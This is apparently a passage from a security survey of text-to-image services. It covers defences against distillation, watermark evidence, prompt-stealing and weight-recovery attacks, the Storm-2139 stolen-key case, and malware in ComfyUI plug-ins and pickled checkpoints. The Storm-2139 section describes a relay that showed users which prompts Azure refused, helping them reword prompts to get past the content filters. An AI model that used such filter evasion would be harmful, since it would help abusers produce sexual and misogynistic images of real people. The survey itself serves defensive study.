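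A rival defence, WaveGuard, described in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026), leaves the decoder unchanged and runs each finished picture once through a separate protective network. The provider can set how much the network may change the picture. Any defence of this type has a lasting weakness, because the copier keeps the pictures and can clean them with methods invented later.

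### Telling copiers from heavy users

Providers can also watch for copying as it happens. Wang and colleagues list signs such as a high volume of requests, regular timing, an unusually wide range of prompts and many near-identical prompts. The provider can slow a suspicious account down, investigate it or give it worse service. For example, when Anthropic suspects that requests to its Fable 5 language model are being used for distillation, it sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

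An online shop that needs backgrounds for its whole catalogue may order 100,000 pictures on many subjects, by program and at regular intervals, just as a copier might. Suppose a service has 10,000 heavy accounts, 10 of which belong to copiers, and a detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag 9 copiers and about 100 honest customers, so a provider that cut off every flagged account would mostly lose honest, high-volume customers.

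Copiers are also harder to spot when they use more accounts. Someone who spreads 100,000 requests over 50 accounts and 30 days makes about 67 a day from each, which is normal for a working designer.

Diao and colleagues found a way to make extra accounts less useful to someone copying the model, without changing the quality of any picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Their method sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts each account's requests in each group. A secret function of the group and the count then determines the noise. One customer's fifth request for a cat gets different noise from her fourth, so she receives as much variety as before. But the fifth cat request from every other account gets the same noise as hers, so a copier with 50 accounts collects many near-duplicates.

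In the simplest version of the defence, without prompts, 50 accounts that each make 20,000 requests receive only 20,000 different pictures in total instead of a million. The bound on the gap between the substitute's performance in training and on new cases normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), where K is the number of accounts and T is the number of requests from each. Under this defence it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times larger. The copier can get round this by making more requests from each account, but that makes monitoring easier.

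Diao and colleagues tested the method with a million pictures spread over 50 accounts. A small model trained on normal pictures had an FID of 8.5 (lower is better), while the same model trained on pictures from the defended service had an FID of 29.8. The pictures that a single account received were as good as those in the original model's published tests.

The defence is fully effective only if the service sorts prompts accurately and shares all the noise. When the service put 70% of requests in the right group, assigned the rest at random and shared 70% of the noise, the FID was 9.2, hardly worse than with no defence. With both figures at 90%, it was 21.1. The test also used 1,000 fixed categories, such as breeds of dog, which are much easier to sort than free text. A copier would lose less by requesting many kinds of image, or by rewording similar prompts, because the requests would then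 be spread across different groups.

The method may also return similar pictures to two strangers who ask for similar things, which a customer who wants a unique logo wouldn't like. Diao and colleagues warn that honest users with many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, would get less variety, and suggest giving these users a separate kind of access.

### Proving that a model is a copy

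Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI forbid customers to use their services or outputs to develop competing models. These terms give the provider grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't prevent anyone from collecting pictures. They are harder to enforce against someone who downloads a dataset from the internet and may never have agreed to them. In either case, the provider first needs evidence that the suspected model was trained on its pictures.

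A watermark that survives training can provide evidence that one image model was trained on another's pictures. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) calls a watermark "radioactive" if a detector still finds it in the pictures made by a second model trained on the first model's marked pictures. *BitMark* (2025) cites findings that earlier watermarks for image models, including diffusion models, were not radioactive.

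BitMark is a watermark for autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The mark carried over to a second model of the same design trained on marked pictures. The detector found it in the second model's output 99.7% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 1% on unmarked pictures.

*SERUM* (2026) claims the first such result for diffusion models. The paper tests its method by training other models on marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. At the same rate of false alarms, the detector recognised 52.3% of cases when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained with a LoRA and 77.1% when all its weights were retrained. It recognised 96.8% for SANA, which belongs to a different model family. Even the lowest of these rates would be useful to a provider who can obtain many pictures from a suspected copy. If the rates apply to single pictures, 100 pictures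 from the LoRA-trained model would set off the detector about 52 times, while 100 from an unrelated model would set it off about once.

A positive result suggests that marked pictures were in the training data, but it does not prove that the developer took them from the service. Many people post such pictures online, and a developer who gathers pictures from the web may pick them up without ever using the service. A large share of marked pictures in the suspect's output would be harder to explain that way. A copier may also try to remove the watermark before training. The figures for BitMark and SERUM do not show how well SynthID, the watermark that OpenAI puts in its pictures, would work, because each watermark works differently.

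A mark in the weights, like the pattern that identifies a tester's leaked copy, helps little because distillation doesn't copy weights. All these methods also work only after a copy has been made. The provider has to find the suspected model and get pictures from it, which is impossible if the copier uses it only in private.

### Recovering prompts and private weights

A finished picture can also reveal the prompt behind it. This matters on marketplaces such as PromptBase, where sellers display sample pictures and keep the prompt hidden until someone pays. In *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a program that describes a sample picture, proposes phrases for its style and keeps those that make a free local model produce a similar picture. It raised the success rate by 25% compared with the best earlier method,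 and adding noise or a visible text watermark to the samples did not stop it. The sellers and marketplaces had agreed to the experiment. Such an attack usually harms the seller, who loses a sale, rather than the model's developer.

Pictures never give a copier a model's exact weights, but a developer can reveal them by publishing modified versions of the model while keeping the original private. A LoRA file on its own is safe in this respect because it doesn't contain the original weights W. The risk comes from publishing weights with the LoRA already added in, W + BA, where B and A are thin tables of numbers. With several such versions, each with its own B and A, an outsider can look for the one table W that differs from each of them only by a product of two thin tables.

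*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes a way to reconstruct a model from several fine-tuned versions of it, and tests it on Stable Diffusion with five LoRAs from an online marketplace. The test measured how much each model's pictures differed from the original's, with 0 meaning identical. A single fine-tuned version scored 0.514, an average of all five scored 0.482, and the reconstructed model scored 0.009. Stable Diffusion's weights were already public, so the researchers could check the result. The method would matter more to a developer who uses LoRAs to train a private model to refuse certain subjects and then releases several of the resulting versions, because outsiders might be able to recover the model as it was before that training. Changing all the weights freely, instead of adding a LoRA, should defeat this particular method, since the changes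 would no longer have such a simple form.

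## How have outsiders got into hosted image services?

With another customer's API key, an outsider can make pictures with a hosted model without having its weights or an imitation of it. In the best-documented case of key theft, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft accuses the group of using stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and of making thousands of harmful pictures there with DALL-E.

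Nearly all the public information about the group comes from Microsoft, which is suing its members, so its claims about them are allegations.

### The Storm-2139 case

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. Its investigators concluded that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

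An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. Even if the letters are all lower case, there are 36^52 possible keys, or about 10^81, so a thief can't guess one. Thieves usually find a copy that the owner has exposed. Programmers sometimes write a key into their code and later publish the code, and thieves run programs that search public repositories for strings that look like keys.

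Microsoft gives two slightly different accounts of how Storm-2139 got its keys. In its February 2025 blog post, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, it writes that the group used "exposed customer credentials scraped from public sources". In the complaint, it acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, and adds that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in data from breaches. Some of the keys may therefore have come from break-ins rather than careless publishing.

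Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote the software, and the providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users typed the prompts and didn't have to steal a key or know how to program.

The complaint describes a program that ran on the user's computer and a relay server that the providers controlled. The program sent each request to the relay, which passed it to Azure with a stolen key and sent the picture back. The relay also saved a copy of the picture and logged the prompt. The software showed users when Azure refused a prompt, and Microsoft alleges that this feedback helped the group find wording that the filters would miss.

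By then, OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E's training data and used techniques to stop it from producing realistic faces of real people. Azure's filters checked both the prompt and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Azure also rewrote prompts to make them safer. Microsoft alleges that the group still made thousands of harmful pictures, including misogynistic ones and sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the number is weak evidence of how well the filters worked.

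Some users may only have wanted free pictures. Microsoft is suing seven users whose names it doesn't know, and it accuses four of them of making abusive pictures. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

Stolen access to a filtered service was easier to use than an open-weight model, which abusers could have downloaded and run without filters. Running a model at home takes a suitable graphics card and some patience with the software, while a customer of Storm-2139 needed only the group's program. DALL-E may also have produced better pictures than the free models of the time.

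### What the court has done

Microsoft filed its first complaint under seal on 19 December 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The complaint named none of the ten defendants, because Microsoft knew them only by their websites, keys and software. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge.

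The court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own servers for analysis, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also granted expedited discovery, which let the company gather evidence earlier than usual and preserve what was on the machines hosting the group's systems.

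The filings became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft then watched members of the group discuss the case on their own channels, guess who the unnamed defendants were and blame one another. Several people Microsoft suspects of being members wrote to its lawyers to accuse others. Some members also posted the lawyers' names, personal information and, in some cases, photographs online.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which names four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them but kept the right to sue again.

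Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists claims under computer-fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering law, along with two older kinds of civil claim. Under copyright law, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 times the defendants got round its access controls, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It makes a second claim of the same size for distributing the tools. Even if Microsoft wins, it may struggle to collect the money from people in four countries.

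The court had also granted a preliminary injunction by the end of February 2025, and Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. It's unclear what has happened since. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, describes the seizure of the group's domains but mentions no judgment, settlement or arrest. It includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a similar result here.

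Microsoft stopped the misuse it had found by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys, not through the lawsuit, according to the complaint. The complaint dates the misuse from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft expects that the group would probably start again if it got new keys.

### What a stolen key costs, and whom

The customers whose keys are used bear the cost first. Microsoft alleges that the group knowingly ran down their balances. The writer of one of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but if 3,500 people each made 20 pictures a day at 4 cents a picture, roughly OpenAI's 2026 price for medium quality, the total would be $2,800 a day.

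A set of slides about the case, apparently from Microsoft, gives the number of compromised keys as 379. Spread across that many keys, $2,800 a day is about $7 per key, which a company with a large cloud bill could easily miss.

An intruder who makes the most harmful pictures may add almost nothing to the customer's bill. At 4 cents each, 2,500 pictures cost $100. A customer who sees a small unexplained charge has no reason to suspect that someone used the account to make sexual pictures of a real person.

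Azure also records the thief's requests as the customer's. When Microsoft confirms that an account has produced enough abusive content, it emails the customer and usually asks for an explanation, so the victim has to account for what the thief did.

Azure also attaches C2PA metadata to each picture, naming Microsoft's service as the source. The group's pictures therefore carried Microsoft's trademark, and the company is suing over this under US trademark law. The label was correct, and someone who finds such a picture can trace it to Microsoft, but Microsoft's logs then lead to the customer whose key was stolen rather than to the group. The group's software could also remove this trail by replacing the metadata with its own.

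Finally, a stolen key lets an abuser avoid the provider's main sanction, which is closing the account. Microsoft approves customers before they can use the Azure OpenAI Service and requires their real name, location and contact details. A thief using a customer's key bypasses this check. If Microsoft suspends the account, it cuts off an innocent company. If it cancels only the key, the relay can switch to another one, and the person typing the prompts may not notice. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user, but this doesn't solve the problem because the thief writes the requests and can omit the identifier or make one up.

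Some stolen keys are probably more useful to an abuser than others. Microsoft lets approved Azure customers loosen the content filters, and it lets some customers with confidential data turn off abuse monitoring, in which case it stores none of their prompts. A key stolen from one of these customers would presumably carry the same exemptions. Microsoft doesn't allege that Storm-2139 had any keys of this kind.

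### Making a leaked key less useful

A key normally works until someone cancels it. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly or, for finished products, to use Microsoft Entra ID, its sign-in service. A program that uses Entra ID proves its identity and receives a token, a pass that it attaches to its requests. The token soon expires, and the program has to ask for another.

The table shows how much a thief could do with a stolen credential before it stopped working, assuming the thief makes one picture every 10 seconds at 4 cents each.

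| Credential | Time the thief has | Pictures | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that nobody cancels for 59 days | 59 days | about 510,000 | about $20,400 |
| Key that the customer replaces every 30 days | 15 days on average | about 130,000 | about $5,200 |
| Token that expires after an hour | 30 minutes on average | 180 | about $7 |

The averages assume that a thief is equally likely to find the credential at any point in its life. Tokens protect well against a thief who finds one in published code, because it has almost certainly expired by then. They protect less against an intruder who controls the customer's server and can keep requesting new ones. Customers also have to choose tokens, because most Azure services use an API key by default, and that key may still work years later.

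The 59 days in the table come from a real leak involving language models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had left a key to at least 60 private or specially trained models in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for secrets, sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The company told GitGuardian to submit a report through its reward programme for security flaws, and the repository disappeared a few hours later.

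The scanner found the key in this case, but the alert went to one person, who apparently didn't act on it. A company can avoid this by also sending such alerts to its security team, and a provider can automatically cancel a key as soon as a scanner finds it in public. Cancelling it may interrupt the customer's service, but a thief may already have the key. Removing the repository isn't enough, because anyone who copied the key can still use it. Scanning code before publishing it is better, and Microsoft advises customers to check code, samples and training material for live keys.

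A customer can also have the service accept a key only from the customer's own network. Microsoft recommends using keys only behind a firewall. A key restricted this way would be useless on a relay run by strangers, whatever the key's age, so this restriction is one of the better defences against the scheme Microsoft describes. It suits a company whose requests all come from a few servers, but it's harder to arrange for a program that runs on customers' phones. Such a program shouldn't contain the key at all. It can send requests to the company's server, which adds the key.

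Spending caps help prevent large bills. If a company normally spends $40 a day and sets a limit of $60, a thief can take about $20 a day, or 500 pictures at 4 cents each. That is still plenty for someone making abusive pictures of a particular person. An alert that only sends an email is weaker than a cap, because the spending continues until someone reads it. With a hard limit, however, a thief who uses up the allowance in the morning takes the company's own service offline for the rest of the day. Giving each project its own key and limit confines the damage to one project.

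Anomaly detection, which looks for use that doesn't fit a customer's usual pattern, can catch misuse that a spending limit misses. In the example above, 3,500 people make 70,000 pictures a day with 379 keys, or about 185 per key. That almost doubles the use of a customer who normally makes 200 a day, but adds less than 1% for one who makes 20,000, so a count of pictures would hardly show the theft from the larger customer. Refused prompts are a better signal. If the filters normally refuse 1 in 1,000 of the larger customer's requests, or 20 a day, and also refuse half of the thief's 185 prompts, refusals rise to about 112. Azure's abuse monitoring already considers how often it finds harmful content in a customer's requests and how severe that content is.

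The provider can also compare traffic across customers, which no single customer can do. A relay sends requests with keys that belong to many unrelated companies, so a provider that sees a hardware shop, a law firm and a school all sending requests from the same address has good reason to suspect theft. Relay operators can respond by spreading their traffic over more addresses, but this takes money and effort.

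According to the slides, Microsoft responded to the case by replacing the 379 keys, notifying the customers, adding alerts to its Defender security products and building new internal tools to detect fraud. It also reported abusive pictures and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The slides list children among the targets of the abusive pictures, though Microsoft's complaint mentions only celebrities.

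### Stored prompts and photographs

An outsider who steals access can make new pictures. Outsiders can also take what other people have already made or uploaded. Azure and OpenAI normally store prompts and pictures for up to 30 days to help catch abuse. Smaller companies may keep everything so that users can look through their old pictures.

An intruder can reach a service's storage with an employee's stolen credentials, as reportedly happened at Suno. Outsiders can also get in without credentials, because a developer may set up a database or storage folder without a password for testing and forget to add one before launch. Anyone who finds its address can then read the contents, and people routinely use programs to scan the internet for such addresses. A subtler mistake involves the links that deliver pictures. Azure's image API, for example, can return a web address from which the customer's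 program downloads the finished picture. If a service's addresses work for everyone and never expire, a leaked list of them is almost as bad as a leaked folder of pictures.

Prompts are sensitive even without the pictures. People may ask for a sexual fantasy, an unreleased product or a former partner by name, and such a prompt is enough for blackmail if it is linked to an email address. Microsoft left the prompts, the pictures and the celebrities' names out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further.

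Uploaded photographs raise a different problem, because the person in the photograph often isn't the user. Someone who uploads a classmate's picture to a photo-editing service puts her face in a database she has never heard of. If the service then makes a sexual picture of her, the database holds the original, the fake and the instruction that produced it. A leak would publish the abuse and might identify her, and she can't change her face as she could a password. The company would also have trouble warning her, since it has the user's contact details and not hers.

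Storm-2139's customers took a similar risk with their own privacy. The relay logged their prompts and saved their pictures on a server that neither they nor Microsoft owned, so the people running it could have kept, sold or published them. Customers who wanted to stay anonymous to Microsoft had to trust the group with a record of their requests.

### Reducing what a leak can expose

The surest protection is to delete the material. A leak at a small service that makes 10,000 pictures a day would expose 300,000 pictures if the service deletes everything after 30 days, but 7.3 million if it has kept everything for two years.

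Slowing down outgoing data does little to protect an image model's weights, and it doesn't protect prompts either. At 1.5 MB each, the 300,000 pictures take up 450 GB, which a thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection needs 10 hours to copy. The prompts, at 400 bytes each, take up only about 120 MB, which the same connection can carry in 10 seconds. An alarm for unusually large transfers might therefore save most of the pictures but none of the prompts. The service can keep email addresses in a separate database, under different credentials, so that someone who steals the prompts can't immediately tell who wrote them.

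Deleting records early also destroys evidence of abuse. The misuse in Microsoft's complaint lasted at least 53 days, longer than Azure's 30-day limit. By the middle of September, the stored prompts from July would have been gone unless Microsoft had set them aside. A service can reduce this conflict by keeping only what its filters flag and quickly deleting the rest, but it then loses evidence of any abuse the filters missed.

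The material that remains should be hard to read or copy in bulk, even for an intruder who took over one reviewer's account. Azure keeps each customer's material logically separate and stores it in the region where the customer's service runs. Microsoft's reviewers can see only items that the monitoring system has flagged. They look them up one at a time by request number, on secured computers, after a manager has approved temporary access. This description comes from Microsoft's own complaint, which was meant to show how well it protects its service. A small start-up is unlikely to have comparable controls.

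### Different mistakes, different traces

Keys are usually stolen after a customer makes a mistake, such as publishing code with the key still in it, or after a break-in at the customer's company. Providers contribute by making long-lived keys the default and accepting them from anywhere. An open database is the service's own mistake. A careful customer can protect a key, but the service's users can't prevent an open database and usually can't check for one.

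Someone using a stolen key has to send every request through the provider, which can see and count them, and cancelling the key ends the theft. By contrast, someone who reads an open database may leave no trace if nobody has turned on its access logs. The company can add a password within minutes, but it can't recover copies already made and may never know whether any exist.

Most incidents have probably not been made public, since a provider that cancels a few hundred keys and refunds the charges has little reason to announce it. Storm-2139 is well known because Microsoft sued, but the company hasn't named the customers whose keys the group used. Microsoft also alleges that the group targeted other AI providers. One defendant adapted the relay to work with Google's cloud service, using what appear to be stolen Google credentials, and two others had versions that worked with several other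 companies' services. The complaint doesn't include the number of customers those companies had to warn.

Open databases are even easier to miss. The public generally learns of one when a researcher finds it and publishes the discovery, or when the law requires the company to report a breach. Neither is likely if the only people who found the database wanted to use its contents. Published cases therefore don't reliably show which failure is more common, or whether either is becoming more frequent.

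## How are self-run image tools and downloaded model files attacked?

Attackers target people who run their own image models to mine cryptocurrency on their graphics cards and steal the passwords and cloud keys stored on their machines. In the best-documented cases, they got in through ComfyUI, either by getting users to install a malicious plug-in or by finding servers left open to the internet. A downloaded model file can also carry malicious code if it is in an older format.

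### What a ComfyUI plug-in is allowed to do

ComfyUI displays image generation as a diagram of connected boxes, called nodes. One node loads the checkpoint, another turns the prompt into vectors, and another runs the denoising network. Users save these diagrams, called workflows, as files and share them. Custom nodes are extensions that add new boxes, for example to enlarge pictures. More than 1,300 existed when the security company Snyk examined ComfyUI in December 2024.

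According to Snyk's *Don't Get Too Comfortable*, a custom node is ordinary Python code, and ComfyUI runs every Python file in its plug-in folder each time it starts. The code has the same rights as the user who started the program. A node can therefore enlarge pictures as expected while also reading that user's documents and saved browser passwords.

ComfyUI also has no login. This does little harm by default, because the program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But people often rent a machine with a powerful graphics card and set ComfyUI to accept outside connections so they can reach it from home. Anyone who finds the address can then use the program as if they were the owner. To require a password, users have to set up a separate program in front of ComfyUI.

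A plug-in can also be dangerous because its author made a mistake. Snyk found that the popular ComfyUI-Impact-Pack did not properly check the names of uploaded pictures, so an outsider could place a Python file in the plug-in folder and ComfyUI would run it at the next start. The developers removed the upload feature. Another plug-in ran text typed into a box as code after an inadequate check. Because a workflow file stores this text, a user of that plug-in could be attacked by opening and running a workflow from a public gallery. Its maintainers did not reply to Snyk, so the team behind ComfyUI-Manager, the tool most people use to install plug-ins, marked it as unsafe.

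Plug-ins also bring in other people's libraries. Comfy Org, the organisation behind ComfyUI, warned in its *ComfyUI statement on the Ultralytics crypto miner situation* that two versions of the Ultralytics library contained a hidden cryptocurrency miner for Mac and Linux. ComfyUI doesn't need that library, but the Impact-Pack plug-in does. Someone who installed the Impact-Pack while those versions were available could have got the miner without either ComfyUI or the plug-in's author doing anything malicious.

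### Plug-ins made to steal

In 2024, a plug-in called ComfyUI_LLMVISION was offered as a way to connect ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. Researchers at vpnMentor who reviewed the code reported that it also stole browser passwords, card details and browsing history and sent them to a Discord server that the attacker controlled.

A group calling itself NullBulge claimed responsibility. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reports that the group described AI-generated art as harmful to the creative industry. A message on the plug-in's GitHub page mocked its developer for having a poorly secured account, implying that NullBulge had hijacked an honest person's work.

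404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies NullBulge as Ryan Kramer, a 25-year-old Californian, and connects his plea to the attack on ComfyUI users. According to MyNewsLA, Kramer admitted in his plea agreement that in early 2024 he posted a program on GitHub and other sites that was presented as an AI art tool but contained a malicious file. If this was the same plug-in, its author and its hijacker may have been the same person. In that case, checking that the file came from the named developer would not have protected users.

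One victim worked for Disney. Kramer took login details from the employee's personal computer and used them to download confidential company data from the employee's Slack account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*. A court later sentenced him to 15 months in prison. Disney lost the data because the employee had installed the program on a home computer, which probably never had the company's security tools.

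The ComfyUI team started planning its own security scanning after the LLMVISION case. Comfy Org's *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) describes AI and code-analysis tools that scan plug-ins for suspicious behaviour and alert human reviewers. According to Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* (2025), someone published two malicious plug-ins in ComfyUI's official registry between 17 and 19 October 2025. The scanner flagged them on the afternoon of 21 October, a maintainer confirmed the finding that evening, and the team banned them the same day, by which time they had been downloaded 790 times.

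The number of victims is probably lower, since some people may have downloaded a file and never started ComfyUI. But a ban doesn't remove a plug-in from machines that already have it. Two readers asked under the post why plug-ins with these names were still available through the Manager, and the page shows no reply.

### Servers left open to the internet

An attacker who finds an open ComfyUI server doesn't have to trick anybody. On 12 March 2026 Censys, a company that scans the internet to see what is connected to it, noticed a suspicious folder on a server whose hosting company had a reputation for tolerating criminals. The owner had left the folder open, so Censys could read his tools, logs and command history. It describes what it found in *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026).

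The attacker's scanner worked through lists of addresses at Amazon, Google and Oracle, where people rent machines with graphics cards. When it found a ComfyUI server, it looked for plug-ins, called custom nodes, that accept Python code as input and run it. Some custom nodes do this on purpose, for users who can program. If the scanner found one, it sent the server a workflow containing hostile code. If it found none but the server had ComfyUI-Manager, it tried to use the Manager to install hostile code. It then deleted the list of recent jobs so that the owner wouldn't notice.

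Censys recovered the log of one round of scanning:

| What the scanner recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses checked | about 6,400 |
| Working ComfyUI servers | 624 |
| Servers with ComfyUI-Manager | 359 |
| Servers that the scanner considered vulnerable | 214 |
| Servers that already had a plug-in able to run submitted code | 80 |
| Successful attacks | 97 |

Most of the 97 successes came through the Manager, the tool for managing plug-ins, rather than through a plug-in that was already there.

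Censys also counted more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers that anyone could reach over the internet. A reachable server may require a login or have no exploitable plug-in, so this count does not measure the size of the botnet, the network of hijacked machines. The 97 successes are better evidence of actual break-ins, although they come from the attacker's own log. Censys saw that the scanner had run into many honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, so some of the machines were probably decoys. When Censys examined the servers listed as vulnerable in the log, many were open, several showed signs of a risky plug-in, and some required a login. Their owners may have added the login after an attack, or the scanner may have been wrong.

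The log doesn't show the total either, because its 6,400 addresses were only about 6% of a list of 105,210. At the same rate, the full list would have contained about 10,000 ComfyUI servers, ten times as many as Censys could see after removing honeypots. So the addresses in this round probably included an unusually high share of ComfyUI servers, or the scanner counted many decoys. But the scanner repeated its rounds every three to four hours, and later rounds may have found servers that the first one missed.

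Hijacked machines mined the cryptocurrency Monero on their processors and Conflux on their graphics cards. The attacker also had software for turning machines into proxies, which pass on other people's internet traffic so that it seems to come from the victim's address. Censys thinks the attacker may have planned to sell access to these proxies. Owners could face a large bill for a rented graphics card and complaints about traffic they knew nothing about.

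Deleting the miner was not enough to remove the malware. The attacker had added a fake plug-in, "GPU Performance Monitor", that fetched the malware again every six hours, and had put hostile code in the workflow that ComfyUI opens when it starts. Copies elsewhere on the disk restored any file the owner removed. A version that Censys analysed in April 2026 updated itself about once an hour and searched the local network for other unprotected services to infect. It also reserved the graphics card for itself, so an owner might first notice the infection when ComfyUI could no longer make pictures.

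### NadMesh

The NadMesh botnet looks for machines running ComfyUI so that it can search them for cloud keys, login tokens and a list of the available AI models. The Chinese security firm QiAnXin observed it spreading in early July 2026. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) explains that the botnet's operator collects the addresses of ComfyUI and similar AI programs using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The botnet scans these addresses before random ones.

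QiAnXin XLab lists more than 20 ways NadMesh breaks into machines, including through badly protected databases and tools that let AI systems run commands. None of the listed methods is specific to ComfyUI. The ComfyUI servers may mainly be a sign that somebody is running AI software on a machine that probably holds valuable credentials, alongside other unprotected services.

Later laboratory work is consistent with this reading. Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026), which credits the researcher German Fernandez with first documenting the campaign in June, describes running the malware on an isolated network with imitation services. The malware requested information from the imitation ComfyUI server but did not attack it. Datadog cautions that its imitation control server never gave the malware any tasks, and that a real operator might have ordered an attack.

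The number of victims is uncertain. The operator's dashboard showed 3,811 different Amazon cloud keys, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), but nobody outside the operation has confirmed the figure. It also covers every kind of machine NadMesh infects, so it doesn't show how many keys came from people who generate pictures.

### A flaw in the plug-in manager

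Neither of these campaigns needed a programming error in ComfyUI itself. A user who keeps the program private but out of date faces a different risk. The history of one flaw in ComfyUI-Manager, listed as CVE-2025-67303 in the public catalogue of security flaws, illustrates it.

The Manager has a security level that determines which risky actions it allows, such as installing plug-ins from unapproved sources. Before version 3.38, it kept this setting in a folder that ComfyUI's web interface didn't protect. According to *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of software flaws, an outsider who could reach the interface could lower the security level or add a hostile source of plug-ins. The attacker could therefore switch off the Manager's checks before installing a plug-in.

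Snyk had found an earlier vulnerability in the same tool. The Manager checked that a requested plug-in was on its approved list, but it didn't check the extra packages to be installed with it. The developers fixed this by checking those packages against the list too.

The severity of the newer flaw depends on the set-up. Tencent Xuanwu Lab, which discovered the flaw, warns in *Arbitrary File Upload Leading to RCE in ComfyUI-Manager* (2026) that attackers could take over the whole server "in out-of-the-box configurations". OSV rates the default set-up, which accepts connections only from the same computer, as not affected. It rates the risk as high for servers open to the internet and medium for those behind a badly configured gateway. The two descriptions are consistent if Tencent meant a server that is exposed but otherwise unchanged.

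The fix moves the settings into a protected folder and raises any security level below "normal". It works fully only with ComfyUI 0.3.76 or later. With older versions, the updated Manager switches to its strictest level and blocks new plug-ins until the user updates ComfyUI. According to Tencent Xuanwu Lab, users also have to move some data by hand afterwards. Users who could no longer install plug-ins may have been tempted to go back to the old Manager.

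Users had a reasonable amount of time to act. The flaw's public record appeared on 5 January 2026 and already named version 3.38 as the fix, according to *CVE-2025-67303 (GCVE-0-2025-67303)* (2026), a page maintained by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation that day. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit monitoring group, first saw attempts on its honeypots on 16 May, more than four months after the record appeared. Its latest recorded attempts, on 28 November, amounted to six connections. This is a small number, and honeypot data doesn't show whether anyone has succeeded.

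But some automatic warnings came late. Many companies use scanners that compare their installed software with databases of flawed packages. GitLab's database entry, *CVE-2025-67303* (2026), is dated 22 June, and OSV's is dated 13 July. A company that relied on either database would have learned of the flaw only after the attempts had begun.

The databases also list different versions as safe. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-67303* (2026) lists releases before 4.0.3 in a separate 4.x series as affected, while OSV treats everything from 3.38 onwards as fixed. If Mend.io is right, a scanner using OSV's rule would approve a vulnerable 4.0.1. A user who had installed the correct version would still have had to check for another flaw in the Manager from the same month, which NVD's *CVE-2026-22777* records in the US government's database.

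None of these advisories counts the installations that stayed unpatched. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-1293* (2026) states that about 14,000 instances are exposed but gives no source, and exposed servers may run any version. Censys's log shows how many servers had the Manager but doesn't break them down by version. A researcher could estimate the unpatched share by checking the version on each visible server. That would still miss machines on private networks, which outsiders can't see but an intruder inside the network could attack.

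### Why opening an old checkpoint can run code

Many older checkpoints, often with names ending in .ckpt or .pt, use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of these instructions make Python call a named function with given values. Developers need this to rebuild complicated objects, but it lets the file's author choose which function Python calls.

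An attacker can take a normal checkpoint and add an instruction that starts a hostile program. When the user loads the file, before anyone has typed a prompt, Python runs that instruction and then reads the weights as usual. The model works, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

The same weakness affects any program that loads pickled data from untrusted sources. Datadog gives the example of LightLLM, a tool for running language models. Versions up to 1.1.0 accepted data over the network without a login and passed it to Python's pickle loader, so an attacker didn't need to persuade a user to download a file.

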